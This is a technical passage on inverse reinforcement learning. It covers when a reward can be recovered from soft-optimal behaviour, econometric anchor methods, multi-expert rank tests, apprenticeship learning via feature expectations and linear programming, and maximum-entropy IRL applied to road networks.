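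An observer who can assume a state-only reward does better in the altered environment. Such a reward fits whenever $R(B) \ge R(A)$, so every fitting reward that isn't constant is higher in B, and planning with any of them makes the agent choose *stay*, move to B and remain there. The restriction excludes the imitation reward and all the shaped rewards given for the act of switching. It requires solving one linear programme instead of none, and it is useful only if the expert's reward depends on the state alone.

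## When does slightly random behaviour give the reward by formula?

An optimal expert's choices show which action is best in each state, but not by how much. A soft-optimal expert, who gives up some reward to be less predictable, also takes worse actions, but takes them less often the lower their value. An observer can therefore work out the differences in value between actions from the expert's action probabilities, and use them to write the reward as an explicit formula with only one unknown number per state. The difficulty is finding these $n$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of states.

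### From the soft Bellman equation to the reward

Let $V(s)$ be the soft-optimal expert's value in state $s$, including its bonus for randomness:

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

The denominator in the formula for the soft-optimal policy is then $\exp(V(s)/\lambda)$, so $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q_\lambda(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = V(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

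The soft Bellman equation gives a second expression for the same quantity, $Q_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$. Setting the two equal and solving for the reward yields

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the expert's policy contains no information about $V$ at all. Replace $V$ by any function $\nu$ of the state, and the resulting reward,

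$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s'),$$

still fits the expert. To check this, move the last term to the left. The action value is now $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s)$. Putting it into the log-sum of exponentials gives $\nu(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$, which is just $\nu(s)$ because the probabilities sum to 1. So $\nu$ solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution, and the policy that goes with it is $\pi$.

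The formula has the same shape as the description of every reward that fits an optimal expert. There, the penalty for an inferior action could be any number from zero downwards. Here it is $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which the observer can calculate. Comparing two actions in one state removes $V$ altogether:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q_\lambda(s,a) - Q_\lambda(s,a').$$

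At temperature 1, an expert who splits 80–20 between two actions reveals that their values differ by $\log 4$, about 1.39. An optimal expert would always take the better action, however small the difference, so its choices would not reveal the size of the difference. The probabilities give $n(m-1)$ equations for the $nm$ entries of the reward, which leaves the $n$ values of $\nu$ free.

A softmax over optimal action values gives almost the same formula. The value of a state is the largest action value instead of a log-sum, so the first term becomes $\beta \log\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\big)$ and the rest stays the same. For both models, the observer must know the temperature, since doubling the reward and the temperature together leaves the behaviour unchanged.

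Setting $\nu$ to zero again gives the centroid reward, $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Rawat and Rust (2026) call this a trivial estimator in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of maximum-entropy methods implicitly makes a similar choice. The probability these methods assume for each trajectory amounts to giving every state the same value, as if the expert cared only about the immediate reward.

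### The same formula in econometrics

Economists had most of this result before machine learning researchers did. Their model, dynamic discrete choice, describes people who make repeated decisions, such as whether to change jobs or replace a machine. The person always takes the best option, but each option carries a bonus or cost that the observer can't see and that changes with each decision. If these bonuses and costs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the soft-optimal formula gives the exact probability that the person chooses each option.

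Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models produce the same action values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded runs when the shocks have mean zero and a scale that matches the temperature. An observer therefore can't tell from any record of behaviour whether an expert likes being unpredictable or has reasons the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust find hidden reasons the more natural explanation for people, because it is unclear why anyone should care about the randomness of their own policy.

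In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used the link between probabilities and value differences to reduce computation. Earlier estimation methods required guessing a reward, solving the forward problem for it, comparing the predicted choices with the data, and repeating with a better guess. Hotz and Miller avoided the repeated forward solutions by putting the observed choice frequencies directly into the equations, a step econometricians call conditional choice probability inversion. As Kang recounts, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that two rewards give the same choice probabilities in a given environment only if they differ by potential shaping, so $\nu$ is the only ambiguity left.

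### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually fix $\nu$ by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state (the anchor action). In John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, and its payoff is the cost of a new engine, which the researcher specifies instead of inferring from behaviour.

Let $g(s)$ be the known reward of the anchor in state $s$, $\pi_0(s)$ the probability that the expert takes it, and $P_0$ the matrix of transition probabilities for an agent that always takes it. The reward formula, applied to the anchor alone, becomes

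$$(I - \gamma P_0)\,\nu = g - \lambda \log \pi_0.$$

This linear system has $n$ equations and $n$ unknowns, and it has exactly one solution because $I - \gamma P_0$ is invertible. The solution $\nu$ is the value of taking the anchor action forever, with $-\lambda \log \pi_0$ added to that action's reward. Putting $\nu$ back into the formula gives the reward of every other action. This works for any behaviour in which the expert takes every action, including the anchor, with positive probability.

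*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a reference policy can replace the single action as the anchor, as long as we know the policy's average reward in each state. The system then has the same form, with the reference policy's transitions in place of $P_0$ and the average of $\log \pi$ under that policy in place of $\log \pi_0$.

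Suppose that in the two-state example, at temperature 1, the expert switches out of A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. If the anchor is *stay*, with reward 0 in both states, the system gives $\nu(A) = 2\log 5$ and $\nu(B) = 2\log 1.25$. The expert gains 2.77 for switching out of A and loses 2.77 for switching out of B. If the anchor is *switch*, again with reward 0, the expert gains 0.92 for staying in B and loses 0.92 for staying in A. Both reward functions reproduce the two 0.8 probabilities exactly.

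Researchers disagree about how much this assumption matters. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because the formula can reproduce any policy with positive probabilities whatever the anchor's value. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions in a new environment. Both points are correct. Every anchor fits behaviour in the original environment, so no amount of data from that environment can show that an anchor is wrong. An observer who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere needs outside evidence for the anchor, such as the price of an engine.

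### When the reward depends only on the state

The state-only assumption is different because the data can contradict it. If the reward does not depend on the action, the right-hand side of the formula must be the same for every action in a state. Comparing each action $a$ with one fixed action $b$ gives

$$\lambda\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)\big] = \gamma\,\big[(P_a - P_b)\,\nu\big](s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a \ne b.$$

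These are $n(m-1)$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward fits the expert if and only if the equations have a solution. Adding a constant to $\nu$ does not affect the equations, so the matrix made by stacking all the differences $P_a - P_b$ has rank at most $n-1$. If the rank is $n-1$, $\nu$ is unique up to a constant, and so is the reward.

With the 80% figures, the equation for A compares switching with staying and gives $\log 4 = \tfrac12(\nu(B) - \nu(A))$. The equation for B compares staying with switching and gives exactly the same thing. So $\nu(B) - \nu(A) = 2\log 4$. Substituting into the formula gives

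$$R(B) - R(A) = 2\log 4 \approx 2.77.$$

The observer has recovered both the direction and the strength of the preference, whereas an optimal expert would have shown only that $R(B) \ge R(A)$.

Suppose the expert instead stays in B with probability 0.9. The equation for B becomes $\log 9 = \tfrac12(\nu(B) - \nu(A))$, while the equation for A still sets the same right-hand side equal to $\log 4$. No $\nu$ satisfies both, so no state-only reward fits. The same is true of the expert from the first section, who earns 1 for staying in B and nothing otherwise. Its log-odds of moving to or staying in B are about 0.35 in A and 1.35 in B, and the difference of 1 is the part of its reward that depends on the action.

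An observer can still run this test with the wrong temperature or discount factor. As long as both stay positive, changing either one only rescales the solution $\nu$, so a solvable system stays solvable, although the recovered reward changes. If small errors in the data make the test fail, Cao and colleagues suggest taking the least-squares solution, which in a certain sense makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

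The rank condition can also fail in ordinary environments. Suppose the states alternate between day and night whatever the agent does. Adding $c$ to every daytime reward and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every night-time reward then cancels over each day and the night that follows, so we can't tell from behaviour whether the agent prefers days. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. A day state is therefore never linked to a night state. When transitions are deterministic, or the available actions are varied enough, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

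In one class of problems, a state-only reward follows explicitly from the value function. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov studied it in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010). In a linearly solvable MDP, the agent does not choose from a list of actions. It chooses the probabilities $u(s' \mid s)$ of the next state directly, and pays for departing from the passive dynamics $p_0(s' \mid s)$, which describe how the state would change without any control. The price is the average of $\log(u/p_0)$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With discounting and a reward $R(s)$, the solution satisfies

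$$u(s' \mid s) \propto p_0(s' \mid s)\,e^{\gamma V(s')}, \qquad V(s) = R(s) + \log \sum_{s'} p_0(s' \mid s)\,e^{\gamma V(s')}.$$

The observer divides how often the agent moves to each next state by how often the passive dynamics would take it there. The logarithm of this ratio gives $\gamma V(s')$, up to a term that depends only on the present state. Subtracting the log-sum from $V$ then gives $R$, and the cost is $-R$. When only recorded runs are available, Dvijotham and Todorov choose the $V$ that makes the runs most probable, which is a convex problem and does not require solving the forward problem. The two-state example with a state-only reward belongs to this class, apart from a constant, if the passive dynamics move the agent to each state half the time.

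### Observing the same reward in two settings

An observer who doesn't want to assume a form for the reward can instead compare experts who share a reward but act in different circumstances. The example now has three rewards that all produce the 80% figures but predict different behaviour in other circumstances. The table shows the probability that an expert in A takes the action that leads to B. In the last column, the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, so *stay* leads to B.

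| Reward (0 for everything not listed) | Original setting | Discount factor 1/4 | Swapped effects in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 for either action in B | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.92 for staying in B, −0.92 for staying in A | 80% | 76% | 42% |
| 2.77 for switching out of A, −2.77 for switching out of B | 80% | 89% | 0.6% |

As an expert cares less about the future, it becomes less determined to move to B if it wants to be there, but more determined if it enjoys the switch itself, because the later drawbacks of having left A matter less. Observing one more expert, with a different discount factor or in the altered environment, is therefore enough to tell these rewards apart.

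In general, each expert has its own unknown value function, but the reward formula must give the same reward for both. Write $P_a$ and $\gamma_1$ for the first expert's transitions and discount factor, and $P'_a$ and $\gamma_2$ for the second's. Then, for every action $a$,

$$(I - \gamma_1 P_a)\,\nu_1 - (I - \gamma_2 P'_a)\,\nu_2 = \lambda\big(\log \pi_2(a \mid \cdot) - \log \pi_1(a \mid \cdot)\big).$$

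This is a system of $nm$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different settings determine the reward up to a constant, if any shared reward exists. Their condition was awkward to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the blocks $[\,I - \gamma_1 P_a \;\; I - \gamma_2 P'_a\,]$ for all actions has rank $2n-1$. For three experts, the corresponding rank is $3n-1$.

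If only the discount factor differs, the condition simplifies to the one for a state-only reward, that the stacked differences $P_a - P_b$ have rank $n-1$. Subtracting the equation for $b$ from the one for $a$ leaves only the combination $\gamma_1\nu_1 - \gamma_2\nu_2$, which that rank fixes up to a constant. The equation for $b$ then gives $\nu_1 - \nu_2$, again up to a constant. Because the discount factors differ, these two combinations determine $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ separately. The observer needs the correct discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) notes that with wrong ones, the rewards that fit may not include the true one.

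Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in every one. They also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares, where the experts differed either in how often the environment randomly moved them to a neighbouring square or in their discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather does. An agent that can't influence the weather behaves the same whether or not it enjoys sunshine. Economic models contain many such variables. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity varied independently, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, but full identification needed 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities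 removed the ambiguity.

Failing to identify the reward may not matter if the observer only wants to predict behaviour. In a grid world with wind, which also evolves by itself, the reward stayed ambiguous however many experts were observed. But the reward recovered from four experts in different winds led to optimal behaviour in new winds. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this too. Every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in a new environment exactly when adding that environment to the system raises the rank by $n$, the number of new unknowns. In that case, observing another expert there would add no information about the reward.

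### Deadlines and chosen environments

A single expert acting under a deadline can provide the same kind of variation, because its policy changes as time runs out. At the last decision, no future reward remains, so the log-odds give the differences in immediate reward between the actions in each state. One step earlier, they also include the difference in value between the states those actions lead to. In the two-state example, the last two decisions are enough to recover the whole reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows the policy in both states and the reward does not change over time.

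*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when this succeeds for deterministic transitions. It uses a graph with one node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. Each run of the expert gives one linear equation, whose coefficients count how often the run visits each pair, without discounting. The reward is unique if these equations have full rank. If every node can reach every other, some long enough deadline makes the reward unique exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

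The day-and-night environment fails this condition because all its cycles have even length. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet the condition. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value should build mazes in which a mouse can stay still. Their test takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions, if the actions have sufficiently varied effects and the observer knows any reward given at the deadline.

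An experimenter who can design the environments can learn how strongly even an optimal expert prefers one state to another. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely. The experimenter first pairs up the $n$ states and, in each pair, lets the expert stay in one state or move to the other. One experiment compares up to $n/2$ pairs at once, so the experimenter can find the best state in about $\log_2 n$ experiments, and the worst state in the same way.

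In every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. A binary search finds this value, and each experiment halves the possible range for every state at once. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.001, about 30 experiments are enough. Each choice shows only which option is better, not by how much, but the experimenter decides which options to compare. The scale remains arbitrary because optimal behaviour can't determine the units of reward.

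Real experimenters can rarely choose transitions freely. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh propose picking at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards. They prove that this greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much. Without further assumptions, however, the program cannot compute the greedy choice exactly, so Amin and Singh approximate it by sampling.

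### The cost of the formula

With anchor actions, the calculation takes $nm$ logarithms, one linear system and one multiplication of $\nu$ by the transition table. Solving the system takes no more work than inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, which is about $n^3$ steps by ordinary elimination. Policy iteration, a standard method for the forward problem, solves a system of the same size at every round, as Rawat and Rust note. The inverse calculation solves only one because the expert has already done the optimising. With a state-only reward or a second expert, the system has more equations but is still linear.

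Faster methods of inversion exist in theory, since matrix inversion has the same exponent as matrix multiplication. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, partly checked by computer, that this exponent is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Shpilka had presented the fast algorithm the month before in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). With that algorithm, the number of operations needed for inversion grows roughly as $n^{2.25}$. For 1,000 states, $n^3$ is a billion and $n^{2.25}$ is under six million, but these figures do not predict running times because the exponent leaves out a constant factor.

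An approximate answer may not require matrix inversion. An iterative method can start from any guess for $\nu$ and repeatedly replace it with $g - \lambda \log \pi_0 + \gamma P_0 \nu$. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with a discount factor of 0.9, about 130 passes reduce it by a factor of a million. A pass takes one multiplication for each non-zero entry of $P_0$. With 1,000 states and ten possible next states for each anchor action, the 130 passes take about 1.3 million multiplications.

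### Errors in rare actions

The formula assumes exact probabilities, but an observer with recorded runs has only frequencies. If the expert visits a state $N$ times and takes an action there with probability $\pi$, the typical error in the logarithm of the estimated frequency is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{\pi N}}.$$

After 1,000 visits to a state, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is 0.03 for an action with probability 0.5 and 0.31 for one with probability 0.01. The rare action's frequency has the smaller absolute error, but taking the logarithm multiplies that error by $1/\pi$. The formula is therefore least accurate for the actions the expert most avoids, which may matter most for safety in a new environment.

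Estimating moderate probabilities also takes a fair amount of data. With 100 visits to each state, the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 that ruled out a state-only reward is about two standard errors, so the observer could easily misjudge whether the reward depends only on the state.

The linear system can magnify these errors further. In the two-state example with *stay* as the anchor, an error of $\delta$ in $\log \pi(\textit{stay} \mid A)$ changes the inferred reward for switching out of B by $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This change is $\delta$ at the example's discount factor of 1/2 and $99\delta$ at 0.99. Choosing an anchor action that the expert takes often helps, but the observer must also know that action's reward.

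Combining two experts can give an unstable answer if their settings are too similar. Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 satisfy the rank condition as well as 0.1 and 0.9 do, but separating $\nu_1$ from $\nu_2$ then involves dividing by their difference, 0.01. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second smallest (the smallest is always zero because of the free constant). A large ratio signals an unstable answer. Errors in the transition probabilities can also make a matrix that lacks the required rank appear to have it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix has the required rank if the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2m}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix.

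If the expert never takes an action in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the formula gives a reward of minus infinity. This happens often. For example, an action with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 visits to a state. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count. With two actions, adding 0.5 gives the missing action a log-probability of −5.3 and adding 0.01 gives −9.2, while the true value is −4.6. Methods that estimate the probabilities with a neural network instead infer the missing ones from similar states.

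## What does it buy to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features?

The formulas for a soft-optimal expert require the probability of every action in every state, and recorded runs rarely contain enough data to estimate them all. A linear reward, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, requires much less data because only the $k$ weights are unknown, however many states there are.

### Feature expectations

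The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature along its runs:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected total of each feature. Two policies with equal feature expectations are therefore equally good whatever the weights are. The observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ by averaging over recorded runs, without working out the expert's policy.

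In the two-state example, let one feature be 1 whenever the agent is in B and the other be 1 whenever it switches. An agent that starts in A and follows a fixed rule can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Discounted time in B | Discounted number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A forever | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to B and stay there | 1 | 1 |
| Switch at every step | 2/3 | 2 |

Let $w_1$ be the weight on being in B and $w_2$ the weight on switching. If the expert switches to B and stays there, comparing the value of this behavior with that of the other two gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 0$ and $w_2 \le w_1/3$. The expert wants to be in B, but it may dislike switching, be indifferent to it or mildly enjoy it.

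An agent can also choose among these behaviours at random before it starts. Its feature expectations are then a weighted average of the rows in the table, so the achievable values fill a triangle. With $k$ features they fill a polytope in $k$ dimensions.

### Matching the expert without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng built their apprenticeship algorithm on this geometry. The simpler of their two versions works by projection:

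1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and call this point $\bar\mu$.
2. Set the weights to $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, which points from the current position towards the expert.
3. Solve the forward problem for the reward $w \cdot \phi$ and compute the feature expectations $\mu$ of the resulting policy.
4. Draw a line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$, and move $\bar\mu$ to the point on it closest to $\mu_E$.
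5. Stop if the distance from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu_E$ is at most $\epsilon$. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the example, the algorithm starts with the policy that stays in A, at (0, 0). The expert is at (1, 1), so the first weights are (1, 1). The best policy under these weights is to switch at every step, which is at (2/3, 2). The point closest to the expert on the line between the two policies is (0.4, 1.2), which gives new weights of (0.6, −0.2). The best policy is now to switch to B and stay there. This matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

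The final weights make switching a cost. But the algorithm uses only $\mu_E$, so it would have gone through the same steps for an expert who enjoys switching a little. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee accordingly covers performance and not the weights. If the true weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1, then

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon,$$

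where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy returned. This policy is a random mixture of those found along the way, and a mixture of at most $k+1$ of them is enough.

Each round multiplies the distance to the expert by at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$, so the number of rounds is at most of the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of states, but the computation in each round does, because each round includes solving a complete forward problem. The bound is also pessimistic. For 64 features and an error of a tenth of the largest possible value, it is around 40,000 rounds before any constant factor, whereas Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 rounds.

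In those experiments, Abbeel or Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, judging by the learned policies they selected by inspection. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful driver and +0.23 for the reckless one. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally made intuitive sense, though their theory gives no guarantees about the weights' values.

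If the true reward differs from a linear function of the features by at most $\eta$ at each step, a policy's value changes by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows.

### Doing better than the expert

A policy that matches a poor expert is also poor. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), avoid this by assuming that the observer knows the sign of each weight. After reversing the features that count against the agent, all weights are non-negative, and one can scale them to sum to 1. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert:

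$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{w}\; \big[w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\big].$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. Its value $v^*$ is never negative, since the learner can always copy the expert. It is positive if some policy beats the expert for every permitted $w$.

Suppose an expert in the two-state example switches at every step, and the observer knows that being in B is good and switching is bad. Going to B and staying there increases the discounted time in B by 1/3 and reduces the discounted number of switches by 1, so the learner gains at least 1/3 whatever the weights are. If the observer didn't know which features were good or bad, it would have to include each feature and its negative. The opponent could then choose weights that penalize any departure from the expert's feature expectations, so $v^*$ would be 0 and the learner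 could only match the expert.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In each round it solves the forward problem for the current weights, then raises the relative weight of the features on which the resulting policy does badly compared with the expert. For $k$ features, the bound on the number of rounds grows with $\log k$, whereas the old bound grew with $k \log k$. Going from 64 features to 128 adds about a sixth to the new bound and more than doubles the old one. The algorithm also works without an expert, because setting $\mu_E$ to zero gives the policy with the best worst-case value.

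### One linear programme instead of many forward problems

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the repeated forward problems with a single linear programme. Its main unknowns are the occupancies $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the programme maximises a number $B$ subject to

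$$B \le \sum_{s,a}\phi_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) - \mu_{E,i} \quad \text{for every feature } i,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} p(s \mid s',a)\,x(s',a) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

and $x(s,a) \ge 0$. The equation for each state balances the visits to it against the ways of arriving there, and any $x$ that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy of some policy. To read off the policy, the learner divides $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. The result is one ordinary policy instead of a random mixture, and its guaranteed advantage over the expert is $v^*$.

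The linear programme has $nm+1$ unknowns and $n+k$ constraints besides the non-negativity conditions. Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's value. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear programme took 11 seconds and the fastest version of the game algorithm took 19 minutes. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 features, the linear programme took about 10 minutes and the fastest version of the game algorithm took about 24.

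The linear programme is faster than the game algorithm and has the same worst-case guarantee, but it did worse when the expert was far from optimal. In a driving simulator, one expert avoided collisions but drove slowly. Averaged over random choices of the true weights, the value of the expert's policy was 6.32, compared with 7.26 for the linear programme's and 8.76 for the game algorithm's. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the expert, the linear programme chooses poorly among them.

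The programme can also recover weights. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value, and here the dual is

$$\min_{w,V}\; \sum_s \alpha(s)V(s) - w \cdot \mu_E \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge w \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)V(s'),$$

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The sum in the objective is the best attainable value under the reward $w \cdot \phi$, so the dual minimises the expert's shortfall. If some permitted weights make the expert optimal, the dual finds such weights. Otherwise it finds those under which the expert loses least. In the example of the expert who always switches, all the weight goes on being in B, and the shortfall is 1/3.

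An observer who does not know the signs of the weights can instead exclude $w = 0$ by fixing one weight at 1 or −1 and letting the others range between −1 and 1. Each choice of weight and sign gives a linear programme, so there are $2k$ to solve. The observer must also exclude any combination of features that equals a constant or a potential-shaping term, because such a combination fits every expert. The observer can then find weights for a tabular MDP in polynomial time, even if no weights fit exactly.

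### Maximum entropy

Matching feature expectations leaves two things open, because many policies have the same feature expectations and many weights fit the same policy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve both by choosing, among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, the one with the highest entropy. This is the distribution that adds no preference beyond what the match requires. If transitions are deterministic, it has the form

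$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{w \cdot f_{\zeta'}},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the vector of feature totals along the path $\zeta$. The weights that achieve the match are also those that make the observed paths most probable.

The average log-likelihood of the observed paths is

$$L(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the expert's average feature total. The first term is linear in $w$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so subtracting it makes $L$ concave. A computer that keeps moving uphill therefore cannot get stuck at a false peak. The gradient is

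$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid w)\,f_\zeta,$$

the expert's feature totals minus the model's. If the model's drivers take too many motorways, the next step lowers the weight on motorways.

When transitions are random, the 2008 method approximates the path distribution by multiplying the exponential of each path's reward by the probabilities of its transitions. This overvalues actions with uncertain outcomes. If an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4, its average value is 2, but the approximation averages the exponentials before taking the logarithm, which gives 3.3.

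The causal version of 2010 avoids the problem by using the soft-optimal expert. Let $V_w$ be the largest attainable sum of expected reward and entropy bonus from the starting distribution. For each fixed policy, this sum is linear in $w$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The objective $w \cdot \mu_E - V_w$ is therefore concave, and its gradient is

$$\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the soft-optimal policy for $w$. With exact feature expectations, the objective equals the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions, multiplied by the temperature. With a few recorded runs in a random environment the two differ because of luck in the transitions, and then only the objective above is certain to be concave.

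Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the problem has the same structure for any convex penalty on the policy, not only negative entropy. The observer can also include constraints on safety costs that the expert had to respect. If no reward in the permitted class makes the expert optimal, the solution is the reward under which the expert is least suboptimal.

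### What one gradient step costs

The program computes the gradient with a backward pass and a forward pass. The backward pass repeats the soft Bellman equation until the values settle, which gives the action probabilities. The forward pass starts from the initial states and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Each sweep of either pass takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, so the program doesn't have to list the paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

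This makes the method efficient but does not give a closed form. At the optimum, the model's feature expectations equal the expert's, which gives $k$ equations in $k$ weights. The weights enter these equations through the solution of the soft Bellman equation, and in general no formula solves for them, so the computer has to search for the weights numerically.

The optimum may also lie at infinity. If the expert always switches out of A and always stays in B, doubling a well-chosen $w$ makes this behaviour more probable, however large $w$ already is. Penalizing large weights or bounding them keeps the optimum finite.

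### Two road networks

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the roads around Pittsburgh. The states were over 300,000 road segments, the actions were 900,000 possible transitions at intersections, and 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The data came from 25 taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. To save time, the program compared each observed route only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes. The objective is still concave under this restriction.

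On 7,403 test trips, the maximum-entropy model's most probable route overlapped with at least 90% of the driver's route in 53% of cases. The fastest route did so in 43% of cases, a maximum-margin method's route in 47%, and the route from a model based on a softmax over optimal action values in about 50%. The lead over the softmax model is statistically significant but small. Ziebart and colleagues explain the difference using an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability, while the softmax model first splits the probability equally between the two initial roads, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each and the third gets 50%.

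Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the approach to a road graph with 200 million states and 110 million training routes. They had to divide the world into regions, compress the graph, and start each backward pass from the values of the best routes, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation. For a fixed reward, the backward pass in this setting has a closed form as a matrix series, but they report that their attempt to use it did not help.

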